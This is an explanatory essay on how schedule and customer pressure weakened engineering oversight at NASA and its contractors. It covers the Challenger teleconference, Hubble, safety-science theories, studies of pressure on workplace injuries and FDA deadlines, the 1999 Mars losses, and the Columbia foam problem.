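Cold became a concern in January 1985, when a Shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53°F, the lowest temperature so far, and engineers found a thick band of black soot between the rings of one joint. Thiokol then squeezed O-rings in the laboratory and pulled the metal away to see how quickly the rubber sprang back. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. In a real booster the joint opened within a fraction of a second of ignition.

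When forecasters predicted temperatures in the low 20s°F for the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah asked for a telephone conference with NASA, which began at 8:45 p.m. Florida time. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F. Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch given this advice.

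Mulloy and George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, disagreed. Hardy said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that he might have asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He said his point was that NASA had flown 24 times with no temperature limit on the joint, and Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch.

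Some evidence supported the NASA managers. A flight in October 1985 had leaked soot past its O-rings at 75°F, so warm weather did not prevent leaks. O-rings had also sealed in two gas tests at 30°F, although not in a real joint. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest for delay, replied that the soot on the cold flight was much worse. He could not quantify the danger when asked, and he had been trying since October to get more data on cold O-rings.

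Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, but Thiokol stayed off the line for about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through the argument again with sketches and photographs, and stopped when they saw nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager then made the decision without the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended the launch, although Thiokol had no new measurements of cold O-rings.

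Normally a contractor had to show NASA that its equipment was ready to fly. Lund testified that on this evening the roles were reversed: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". No one could prove that. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, later pointed out to Boisjoly that five of Challenger's six field joints did not fail, so a proof that they all would have failed would have been wrong. The evidence was too thin to settle the question either way, so the decision depended on who had the burden of proof. If Thiokol had needed to show that the joint was safe at 31°F, it could not have done so, and NASA would have waited.

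The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their advice at Marshall's urging, "to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that the NASA managers' remarks had much effect on him, and Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. Both may have been sincere, since a contractor that depends on one customer can understand what that customer wants without being ordered to do it.

The disagreement went no higher than Marshall. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to tell Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole Shuttle programme. Later that night Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich to warn him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas, but they did not mention the O-rings. Marshall's director heard in the morning that Thiokol had raised a concern and resolved it, and he did not pass this on. The launch director testified that he would not have launched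 if he had known.

### What the flight record showed about cold

In 1989 the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley published an analysis of the risk of O-ring failure at 31°F, the temperature of Challenger's joints at launch, and at 60°F. A simple count of earlier flights also shows the effect of cold. During the teleconference, the argument about temperature came down to comparing two flights with soot in their joints, one cold and one warm. That comparison made temperature look unimportant, but it left out the flights with no damage.

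NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 earlier flights, and the Rogers Commission listed the joint temperature and any damage for each. Four of the flights launched with joints below 65°F, and all four had gas or heat damage in the field joints. Only three of the 19 flights at 66°F or above had such damage. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is about 0.4%. The stronger leak check might account for some of the difference, because all four cold flights came after its introduction. But among the 15 flights with the stronger check, the chance is still only about 1%.

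A logistic regression on the same list, a standard method for estimating how a probability changes with temperature, predicts damage to about one of the six field joints at 60°F and about five at 31°F. The second figure is very uncertain, because no Shuttle had flown colder than 53°F, and the data are compatible with anything from one damaged joint to all six. Damage also did not mean failure, since one of the two rings had always held. Still, these results did not support a launch at 31°F. Waiting for a warmer day would have done little harm, and the forecast for the few degrees above 53°F was based on actual flights.

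Boisjoly could have made the simple count during the half-hour break if he had been given the temperatures of all the flights. The count would have given him a better answer when someone asked for a number. It is less clear whether it would have changed the decision. In an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman contrasted engineers' estimates of the risk of losing a Shuttle with managers' much lower ones. People with such different estimates can look at the same count and disagree about whether to fly.

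### The "silent" safety programme

NASA's safety staff were responsible for compiling that list of flights but had not done it. Marshall's head of reliability and quality assurance told the Rogers Commission that when the data was assembled properly, it "just jumps off the page at you". After many hours of testimony, the Commission noticed that no witness had mentioned the safety staff, and it titled its chapter on them "The Silent Safety Program". Nobody had thought to invite them to the teleconference, and they had no representative on the team that managed the countdown.

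NASA's chief engineer at headquarters, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth, together about a third of one full-time job. At Marshall, the safety and quality staff shrank as the flight rate rose, and they reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of the hardware they were supposed to check. Kennedy Space Center had many safety offices, but most reported to the people in charge of preparing the Shuttle for launch.

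NASA had weakened these checks deliberately. After four test flights it declared the Shuttle operational, and it assumed that routine flights needed less safety work. A panel that had looked for dangers to Shuttle crews stopped meeting around 1980. In 1983 the programme stopped requiring centres such as Marshall to report safety problems and trends to the programme manager. The safety director who proposed this change later said the reports were unproductive for an operational vehicle. But the Shuttle was still new, and more flights meant more faults to follow up.

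The outside panel of senior advisers that Congress set up after the 1967 Apollo fire was still at work, but the Commission found no sign that it had ever examined the booster joint. The panel had at most nine members to cover all of NASA, and the Commission did not blame it. For the Shuttle, the Commission proposed creating a strong central safety authority and a working-level panel devoted to flight safety.

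A central authority of this kind would probably have changed the Challenger decision if it had the power to stop a launch. Marshall's managers had received a warning from qualified engineers in time to act on it. An official with no customer to please and no launch date to meet could have returned the burden of proof to those who wanted to launch, and could have told Aldrich about the warning. Adding safety engineers without the power to stop a launch might have changed nothing, because Ray and Miller had understood the problem with the joint since the 1970s and NASA had flown it anyway.

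The same authority would have been less useful at Hubble unless it also employed people who could read an optical test. The decisive results never reached a qualified reviewer, and an official who read only the final report would have thought the mirror was better than its specification required. The Allen board therefore asked for quality assurance staff with proper expertise and free access to every part of a project, as well as the power to stop work and their own line to top management.

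Marshall's treatment of bad news was part of the trouble in both cases. The Commission was troubled by a tendency among Marshall managers to contain serious problems instead of reporting them. NASA's board found that Marshall had apparently regarded problems raised at reviews as signs of bad management. Managers who believe this have a reason to keep problems out of reviews, no matter how many reviews the rules require.

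By 1990 NASA had a central safety office responsible for all its programmes, headed by George Rodney, who wrote the quality report on Hubble and sat on Allen's board. But Perkin-Elmer had finished the mirror years before, and nobody questioned its shape again. The telescope went into orbit eight years after the mirror's final test and almost four years after the Rogers Commission reported. One of the images with curved stripes, dated June 1982, was still in a Perkin-Elmer employee's notebook.

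## How researchers explain and measure the effect of pressure, 1984 to 2020

The inquiries into Hubble and Challenger explained what went wrong at Marshall and its contractors, but could not show how common such failures are or whether the same remedies would work elsewhere. Sociologists, engineers and economists have looked for more general explanations. They disagree about how much oversight can achieve and whether managers under pressure know what risks they are taking.

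### Whether some accidents are unavoidable

The sociologist Charles Perrow started from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several small faults combined in a way the operators could not understand in time. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that such accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that each event quickly triggers the next, leaving no time to stop and think. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design, not because they are frequent.

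According to the Navy's reconstruction, the loss of Thresher had both properties. A leak quickly made the boat lose propulsion, and a separate fault, ice in the air pipes, became fatal only because the crew now depended on compressed air.

Testing is poorly suited to finding combinations like this. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and every backup device adds more. Perrow also thought that managers of such systems faced contradictory demands, because tight coupling requires central command and strict obedience to procedure, while complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise. According to AHRQ's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a US health agency's summary of the book, a major accident in some settings becomes more probable over time whatever anyone does to increase safety. If so, oversight matters most early, when people can still simplify the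 design, add slack or decide not to build the system.

From the mid-1980s, researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, studied organisations that seemed to have avoided this problem, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found constant training, spare staff, rehearsals of failure and a habit of learning from near misses. Their answer to Perrow's contradiction was that the same crew could follow the rulebook in routine work and, in an emergency, defer to whoever knew most, regardless of rank. An overseer who accepts these findings should protect the time and staff these practices need, as well as inspect the finished product.

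The Berkeley group had chosen organisations for their success, so it could not easily tell which habits produced that success. *Organizing for Reliability* acknowledges that the units in the original studies were parts of larger organisations and not necessarily representative. It also tells a story, probably invented, about an officer who asked why one member of a gun crew always stood aside with his fist clenched. A veteran of the First World War explained that the man was in the position once used to hold the crew's horses. A researcher who didn't know this history might have listed the habit among the causes of good gunnery. *High reliability organizations* (2019) leaves open whether the ideal is "more chimera than reality".

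Perrow's theory has the opposite weakness. No safe record can refute it, because an accident may still happen. He did accept that air traffic controllers had reduced both complexity and coupling through better organisation and equipment, which concedes a good deal to the other side. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper that draws many of its examples from aerospace, calls him unnecessarily pessimistic. His theory also fits Hubble and Challenger poorly, because in each case one part was faulty and instruments or engineers had given warning of it. Perrow gives good reason to doubt that any set of tests can cover everything, but a part already under suspicion should still be tested.

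### Calculated risk or gradual acceptance

One view of Challenger is that the managers knew the joint was dangerous, weighed the danger against the schedule and the customer, and chose to launch. They need not have been wicked to do so. A manager who bears only a fifth of the loss from a failure can rationally turn down a test that is worthwhile overall. Thiokol's reversal fits this account, because its managers changed their advice without any new data on cold O-rings. The remedy would be to change what managers stand to lose, through penalties or damages, or to give the decision to someone who has no launch date to meet.

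Vaughan rejected this view in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She concluded that the managers had largely followed NASA's own rules. Over several years, they and their engineers had explained each new instance of damage, widened the range they considered acceptable, and taken the result through official reviews. By January 1986 they regarded O-ring erosion as a problem they understood. In her account, pressure mainly shaped what everybody took for granted, long before the teleconference. In a short summary for wildland firefighters, Vaughan (1997) emphasised organisational conditions that existed before the launch decision and a pattern of early warnings that people ignored or misread.

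If Vaughan is right, penalties will have little effect, because managers who believe a design is safe don't expect to face them. They need an outsider to compare the current design with the original requirement, not with last year's exception. The outsider would also have to be replaced from time to time, because auditors can get used to a defect too.

The record supports Vaughan best on the years before the launch, when Thiokol's erosion limits and Mulloy's waivers were clearly documented, because people who think they are doing something disgraceful do not usually leave such a record. Her account is weaker on the last night, when Thiokol's managers overrode their engineers and Marshall's managers did not tell the head of the Shuttle programme about the dispute. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Slater and Pomeroy, 2024) criticises explanations that rest on a single cause, such as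 normalization of deviance, and instead maps the decisions made across NASA and its contractors. The two accounts imply different safeguards, and Challenger needed both. Auditors could have periodically challenged the slow acceptance of damage, but at 11 p.m. on the last night only somebody with the power to stop the launch could have helped.

### Drift towards the boundary

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen pictured daily work as a point moving inside three boundaries. Beyond the first the organisation goes bankrupt, beyond the second the staff are overloaded, and beyond the third an accident happens. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first boundary, and staff find easier ways to do their jobs to stay away from the second. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the third, and when they are strong, Rasmussen wrote, behaviour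 "will very likely migrate toward the boundary of acceptable performance". His explanation doesn't require a manager who calculates the trade-off or a shared belief that the defect is harmless.

People notice a budget overrun or an exhausting week at once, but they may not know where the accident boundary is until they cross it. Several layers of protection can make the boundary harder to see, because removing one layer has no visible effect while the others still work. Suppose a department cuts its checks by 5% a year. Each cut might seem too small to cause alarm, but the department would be doing about 60% of the original checks after ten years and 36% after twenty. The Navy's auditors found a similar decline when they examined SUBSAFE about two decades after its founding.

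Rasmussen doubted that a wider safety margin would last, because people would adapt to it and use it up. He preferred to make the boundary visible and teach people to recognise when they were near it. An overseer following this advice would measure the remaining margin as well as check that everyone has signed the forms. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned his account into a computer simulation and reproduced the drift. This shows that his argument is coherent, but it is not evidence that real organisations behave this way, because the researchers built the pressures he described into the model.

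### How skipped prevention creates more pressure

Cutting prevention can itself add to the pressure, which Rasmussen treated as coming from outside the work. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, the management scholars Repenning and Sterman (2001) described a loop they developed from maintenance and improvement programmes in manufacturing. When output falls short, managers press people to work harder, and people find the hours by skipping maintenance, training and improvement. Output rises at once, but the skipped work later leads to breakdowns and defects, which take up more hours and make output fall short again.

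A hypothetical team has 100 working days a month and normally spends 20 on prevention, 20 on repairs and 60 on production. Each day of prevention it skips adds two days of repairs the next month. In month 1, it moves ten days from prevention to production to meet a deadline. In month 2, repairs therefore take 40 days, and the team drops prevention altogether to keep production at 60.

| Month | Prevention | Repairs | Production |
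|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| 2 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| 3, if the cuts continue | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 3, if the team restores prevention | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| 4, after restoring prevention | 20 | 20 | 60 |

The first cut to prevention looks like a success. By month 3, the team is producing a third less than normal and has no prevention left to cut. It can recover only by producing a third of its usual output for a month, which few managers with a deadline would choose. Even with the recovery, the team loses 30 days of production over the four months in return for the ten it gained at the start.

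Managers can easily misread the loop. When output rises under pressure and later falls, they may conclude that the staff are lazy and need more pressure. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) called this kind of mistake self-confirming. *The Capability Trap* extends the theory to American health care and to the fatal collapse of a Minneapolis highway bridge, though it is much easier to find examples that fit the theory than to show that the loop caused them.

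A final safety review does not break this loop. It may keep a bad product from being released, but it comes after prevention work has been cut, and rejecting the product adds to the pressure on the team. Protecting the budget and staff for prevention throughout the programme would do more to break the loop.

### What a second reviewer adds

A common response to a failed review is to add another. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, the political scientist Heimann (1993) analysed this choice in terms of the two errors a reviewer can make: passing an unsafe design and blocking a safe one. Political superiors want few of either. In *Acceptable Risks*, his later comparison of NASA with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Heimann explains that they tell such agencies not to delay important technology and not to let a major accident happen.

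The arithmetic is simple if reviewers make their mistakes independently. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, worked it out for business projects. If one reviewer approves a project with probability *p*, two who must both approve will let it through with probability *p*². If either can approve it alone, the probability is *p*(2 − *p*). Suppose each reviewer passes an unsafe design 10% of the time and blocks a safe one 10% of the time:

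| Arrangement | Passes an unsafe design | Blocks a safe design |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% |
| Two, and both must approve | 1% | 19% |
| Two, and either can approve | 19% | 1% |
| Two who must both approve but always make the same mistakes | 10% | 10% |

Adding a second reviewer cuts unsafe approvals by 90% but nearly doubles false alarms. If 2% of 1,000 designs are unsafe, a single reviewer passes two unsafe designs and blocks 98 safe ones. Two reviewers in series pass 0.2 unsafe designs on average and block about 186 safe ones. The second reviewer thus prevents 1.8 losses and adds 88 false alarms. If a loss costs $1 billion, the second review is worthwhile as long as a false alarm costs less than about $20 million. But a programme that bears only a fifth of the loss would save money by dropping the second reviewer once a false alarm cost it more than about $4 million. Review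 can therefore be worthwhile even when programme managers who call it excessive are correct that it produces many false alarms.

The safety gain from a second reviewer depends on the two reviewers making mistakes independently, and it disappears if they always make the same ones. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, the pair passes 5.5% of unsafe designs, more than five times as many as if their mistakes were independent. Reviewers who rely on the same data, share a manager or fear the same customer are likely to err together. At the Challenger teleconference, Thiokol and Marshall both argued about temperature from the same two sooty flights, so having two organisations in the discussion added little.

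A deadline also affects every reviewer at once. If it makes each reviewer pass 30% of unsafe designs instead of 10%, two reviewers in series will pass 9%, almost as many as one reviewer without a deadline. A manager can also make one approval enough where two are required, by asking the same people or others again after a refusal until someone agrees. Something close to this happened at Thiokol the night before the Challenger launch.

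### Why accident reports cannot settle the matter

Most of the evidence for these explanations comes from accidents, which makes it hard to tell how dangerous cutting a test is. Suppose 300 of 1,000 programmes cut an important test and, as in the earlier worked example, the chance of a fatal loss is 2% without the test and 0.4% with it. On average, six of the programmes that cut the test will suffer a loss, along with about three of the 700 that kept it. Investigators who study those nine losses will find that about two-thirds of them occurred in programmes that had cut the test.

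That proportion means little until somebody counts the programmes that had no accident. Here only 30% of all programmes cut the test, so the losses are concentrated among them. If two-thirds of all programmes had cut it, investigators would find the same proportion among the losses even if the test were useless. Investigators lack information about the 294 programmes that cut the test and had no accident, because there is rarely an inquiry into a success. The engineers on the Challenger teleconference made a similar mistake by leaving out the undamaged flights.

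Hindsight adds to the difficulty. Investigators who know which part failed search the files for warnings about it and often find some, but a successful programme may have just as many warnings about parts that held. Vaughan later studied air traffic control, which *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2023) treats as a "negative case", an organisation that mostly gets it right. This provides only one successful organisation to compare with the failures, but many accident theories have no such comparison.

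Case studies are still the best way to learn who knew what, when they knew it and why the information went no further. They revealed that Hubble's measurement engineers had complained to their managers, and that nobody invited the safety staff to the teleconference before Challenger's launch. Statistics on a thousand programmes would not have shown either fact. An inquiry can also repeat a neglected test and show that it would have found the fault. But to estimate how much pressure raises the risk, researchers also need to observe people who were not under pressure. Three studies published between 2008 and 2017 do this, but the only study described here that compares oversight designs is an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

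### Near misses in the laboratory

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failure or a near miss, in which only chance had prevented failure. Participants rated the manager who had the near miss about as highly as the successful one and clearly higher than the one whose mission failed, so an organisation that promotes people on this basis will reward luck and learn nothing from its near misses.

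Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change later decisions. Participants chose between a safer and a riskier course for a simulated Mars rover. All of them saw data on the chance of failure, and one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier course more often and felt that the risk was lower.

Lowering a risk estimate after a safe outcome could be partly sensible, since surviving a danger is weak evidence that it is smaller than it looked. Suppose an engineer thinks the chance of disaster is equally likely to be 2% or 20%, which averages 11%. After one safe outcome, the engineer should lower the average to about 10%. This small reduction is justified only if nothing about the event itself was alarming. If an O-ring lost nearly twice the predicted amount of rubber, the engineer should raise the estimate. Dillon and Tinsley considered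 this kind of rational updating, and distinguished the risk people calculate from the risk they feel.

In a follow-up, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. People took more risk after a near miss they saw as a disaster that did not occur, but became more careful after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened. The same pattern appeared in decisions about hurricanes and about an oil rig in the path of a storm. This suggests that safety reporting could be improved inexpensively by recording how close the event came to disaster as well as the fact that everyone survived.

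The experimenters randomly assigned who received the near-miss information, so they can be fairly confident that it caused the difference. The studies support one step in Vaughan's account, from surviving a danger to accepting it. But the participants had no crew, career or delivery date at stake, and the experiments did not vary schedule pressure.

### Injuries at firms that just meet their forecasts

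To study pressure in real workplaces, the accounting scholars Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, used the earnings forecasts that stock market analysts publish. Missing a forecast can sharply lower a company's share price. eBay's fell 22% when it missed a quarterly forecast by a penny, according to the scholars' own summary of their work, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Firms that exactly meet or barely beat a forecast are more likely than others to have strained to do so.

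Caskey and Ozel matched earnings forecasts with injury records that the US workplace safety agency had collected from individual workplaces between 2002 and 2011. Their sample had 35,350 yearly observations from sites belonging to 868 firms and excluded finance and regulated industries. At firms that met or just beat the forecast, about one worker in 24 suffered an injury or illness, compared with one in 27 at firms that missed it or beat it comfortably, according to OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety*. For a firm with 10,000 workers, that is about 46 more cases a year. After the researchers allowed for other differences, rates were still 5% to 15% higher in periods when a firm met or just beat its forecast.

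The higher rates were associated with heavier workloads and with unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which includes training and maintenance. Rasmussen's account of cost pressure and Repenning and Sterman's account of skipped prevention would both predict this. The link was stronger where fewer workers belonged to unions and where a firm's insurance premiums depended less on its injury claims. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis, because managers have less reason to attend to safety when neglecting it has few consequences for them.

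The earnings targets were not assigned at random, so something else may explain part of the gap in injuries. A surge in orders, for example, could both bring a firm up to its forecast and tire its workers. But a firm under pressure may also report fewer of its injuries, in which case the true gap is larger. These injuries are far more common than the loss of a spacecraft, and managers who let them rise do not necessarily neglect the risk of such a disaster.

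*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at firms that more analysts followed, and the link was stronger where unions and internal governance were weak. Managers also discussed safety more often on earnings calls when more analysts were present. These findings suggest that financial markets are not simply bad for workers. Outside attention can make managers more careful in general, even though a target just within reach makes them less careful in the quarter when they need to meet it.

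### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The third study concerns the FDA's drug reviewers. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees, and in return the agency has promised to decide on applications by set deadlines. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008 the agency aimed to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs. In March 2008 the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the agency approved shortly before a deadline later proved more dangerous than others.

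The FDA objected at once, saying it could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug centre, added that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that in July Carpenter acknowledged mistakes the agency had found, said the FDA's records also contained errors, and published new figures.

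Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm* reported that, in the corrected data for 1993 to 2005, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others. That is roughly 13 drugs against 11. If the timing made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The conclusion still held after the correction, but with so few dangerous drugs, a handful of further changes to the records could weaken it considerably. The 88 drugs are only 28% of the total, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority", so the two sides probably counted differently.

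Even if the figures are right, the deadline may not be the cause. Reviewers approve a plainly good drug early and spend longer on a doubtful one, so doubtful drugs will cluster near the deadline with or without pressure. Drugs that the agency approved just after missing a deadline make a better comparison, since reviewers presumably found those difficult too but took more time. Faster decisions may do harm, but they also help patients who need a good new drug, and 85% of the near-deadline drugs had no severe problem of this kind.

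The FDA does not develop the drugs it reviews, and a company that dislikes its decision cannot take the application to another American regulator. In those respects it is far more independent than anyone who reviewed Challenger's boosters, although industry fees provide much of its funding. If Carpenter is right, that independence did not protect it from the pressure of its own deadline. A technical authority outside the programme may therefore need the right to take more time as well as to refuse approval.

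## The Mars losses, Columbia and NASA's technical authority, 1992 to 2006

Daniel Goldin took charge of NASA in April 1992, when the agency had more projects than its budget could support. He tried to get more missions from the same money under the slogan "faster, better, cheaper". In 1999 NASA lost two Mars spacecraft to faults that ordinary tests could have exposed. On 1 February 2003 the Space Shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing its crew of seven. NASA had run a headquarters safety office since shortly after the Challenger accident in 1986.

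### More missions, each cheap enough to lose

There was a good case for applying the policy to robotic spacecraft. Suppose NASA can buy either one large probe with a 95% chance of success or five small ones with an 80% chance each. Each small probe is four times as likely to fail, but on average four of the five will work, and the chance of losing all five is about 0.03%, compared with a 5% chance of losing the large one. Engineers can also use newer equipment and apply what they learn from each flight to the next. The early results were encouraging. Mars Pathfinder landed a small rover in July 1997 for a fraction of the cost of the Viking landers of the 1970s. The approach also led to many more robotic launches, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003).

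This calculation assumes that the probes fail independently. Probes that share a contractor, a project office and a tight budget, as Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander did, may well fail for related reasons.

Mars Climate Orbiter reached Mars on 23 September 1999 and disappeared. On the way, it had often fired small thrusters to keep itself steady, and each firing nudged it slightly off course. Ground software from Lockheed Martin, which built the orbiter, calculated these nudges in pound-force seconds. The navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory read the figures as newton-seconds, the unit in the specification. One pound-force second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so they underestimated every nudge by that factor. The errors added up, and the orbiter flew far too low into the Martian atmosphere. Investigators found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software end to end.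 The navigators had noticed a problem with the figures, but they raised it informally and nobody followed it up.

NASA lost contact with Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999 as it began its descent. Nobody has recovered the wreck, so the cause can only be inferred. Sensors in the lander's legs were supposed to shut down the engines at touchdown. When the legs sprang open high above the ground, the jolt could produce a brief false signal. The software would have stored that signal and acted on it about 40 metres up, cutting the engines. Engineers had tested the leg opening before launch, but the sensors were wired incorrectly, so the false signal could not appear. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test.

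NASA asked a team under Thomas Young, a retired aerospace executive, to review its Mars programme. The team concluded in 2000 that both missions had been badly underfunded for what they had to do. It accepted small, cheap missions as long as managers funded them properly and followed sound engineering practice. That seems right. The policy allowed for some failures in trying new things, but losing a spacecraft through a confusion of units added nothing to knowledge of Mars.

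After the losses, NASA gave more work to its software verification facility in Fairmont, West Virginia, which had opened in 1993 to check projects' software independently. The independent verification that NASA now requires for its largest projects comes from this facility. The facility could plausibly have caught the lander's error, which was in flight software, but the orbiter's error was in a program used on the ground, which a project could easily leave off its list of critical software.

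### A smaller workforce for the Shuttle

The Shuttle programme also had to save money. From 1994 the White House budget office made NASA cover cost overruns on the International Space Station from its human spaceflight budget, where the Shuttle was the only other large programme. The Shuttle's budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. Its workforce fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. Contractor staff fell by 40% and NASA's own staff by 55%, which left NASA with fewer people who could check the work relative to the number doing it.

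In 1995 a committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of NASA's early flights, gave an engineering argument for going further. It called the Shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended much less NASA oversight, with a single company in charge of operations. The outside safety panel that Congress had created after the Apollo fire replied that this smacked of complacency. José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton that NASA was dismantling its best protection, the system in which government and contractor teams checked each other.

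NASA went ahead in 1996 and signed a contract with United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Rockwell, that rewarded launching on time and let the company keep 35% of any savings. The company could earn performance fees only after it had passed a series of safety "gates". The gates were a sensible answer to the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described, but they depended on NASA being able to measure safety, and NASA was giving up tens of thousands of its own mandatory inspections. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the Shuttle programme from headquarters, resigned that year when Goldin moved its management back to Johnson Space Center, where it had been before Challenger. He returned in 2002 as NASA's safety chief.

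It is hard to prove that the cuts made the Shuttle more dangerous. A 1994 review found that the early savings had come mainly from efficiencies. In November 1996 the safety panel found no unacceptable new risk, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no evidence that merging the contracts had by itself added technical risk. But after two close calls on one flight in July 1999, an independent team warned that the desire to save money was weakening risk management. The team wanted NASA's safety organisation to provide independent oversight again, rather than act only as a "safety auditor". NASA stopped the staff cuts in 2000.

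### How foam strikes became acceptable

The Shuttle's external tank held extremely cold liquid fuel, and a layer of foam kept ice from forming on it. NASA's original specification did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the Shuttle, because parts of the Shuttle's heat shield were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark them. Despite this rule, debris hit Columbia on its first flight in 1981, and technicians had to replace more than 300 heat shield tiles. The tank kept shedding foam on later flights. Pictures exist for 79 flights, and they show foam loss on 65 of them.

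Because every Shuttle hit by foam came home, managers began to treat the damage as a repair job. In 1986 Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager who had not heard about the O-ring dispute before Challenger's launch, told the Rogers Commission that the handling of foam was an example of good risk management. In December 1988 debris from a booster knocked a tile off Atlantis, and mission control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. The commander later said that the heat of re-entry might have burned through the hull if a thick aluminium plate had not happened to lie under the missing tile.

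Some of the largest pieces came from the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam shaped by hand near the struts that joined the Shuttle to the tank. In October 2002 a piece of about 240 cubic inches broke off and gouged the insulation on a booster. NASA's film analysts recommended recording this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have obliged NASA to solve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. NASA had recorded every earlier bipod loss it knew of as an anomaly. This time a panel under Ron Dittemore, the Shuttle programme manager, instead told the tank's project office to find the cause. The deadline fell after the next flight, and was later postponed until after Columbia's.

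At the review for the next launch, the tank's manager argued that foam had never done dangerous damage, that experienced workers had applied the foam and that the design of the ramp had not changed. The manager was wrong about the design, which had changed. The headquarters safety office then estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area, a calculation the board called a "sleight-of-hand effort". The office had counted only the flights since the last loss it knew of, and it had included the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to shed foam.

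The board counted seven losses of bipod foam, including Columbia's, in 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10%. Even the four losses that NASA knew of in October 2002 came to nearly 6% of such flights. NASA was about to fly twice before the tank office reported. The chance of losing bipod foam on at least one of those two flights was 2% by the safety office's figure and 19% by the board's.

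O'Connor questioned the argument for flying, and the review changed its description of foam from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to an "accepted risk". This was a more honest description, but nobody modified the tank.

### The countdown to Node 2

In 2001 the Space Station was $4 billion over budget, and the White House in effect put NASA on probation. The agency had two years to show that it could build a reduced station on time and within budget, or it would get nothing larger. Young, now chairman of a task force on the station's costs, had proposed this test. His task force also suggested limiting the Shuttle to four flights a year. Shuttle planners calculated that at that rate they could launch Node 2, the last American part of the reduced station, by 19 February 2004. Sean O'Keefe, who had presented the White House's plan to Congress, became head of NASA.

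By all accounts the date was realistic when managers approved it. Then technical problems grounded the fleet in the summer of 2002 and a Russian flight was delayed, but NASA kept the date. It now had to fly ten missions in less than 16 months. Four of them were scheduled for the last five months, a slightly faster pace than in 1985, the year before Challenger. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the launch.

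Each month the programme managers showed O'Keefe how many days of margin remained. They recovered days by scheduling work over the holidays, planning a third shift, reducing structural inspections and cutting the scope of tests on station hardware. They also skipped or postponed some tests that NASA had previously called requirements. By December 2002 they still expected Node 2 to launch between 19 March and 19 April, one or two months late, but they kept the 19 February target and were giving up tests to try to meet it.

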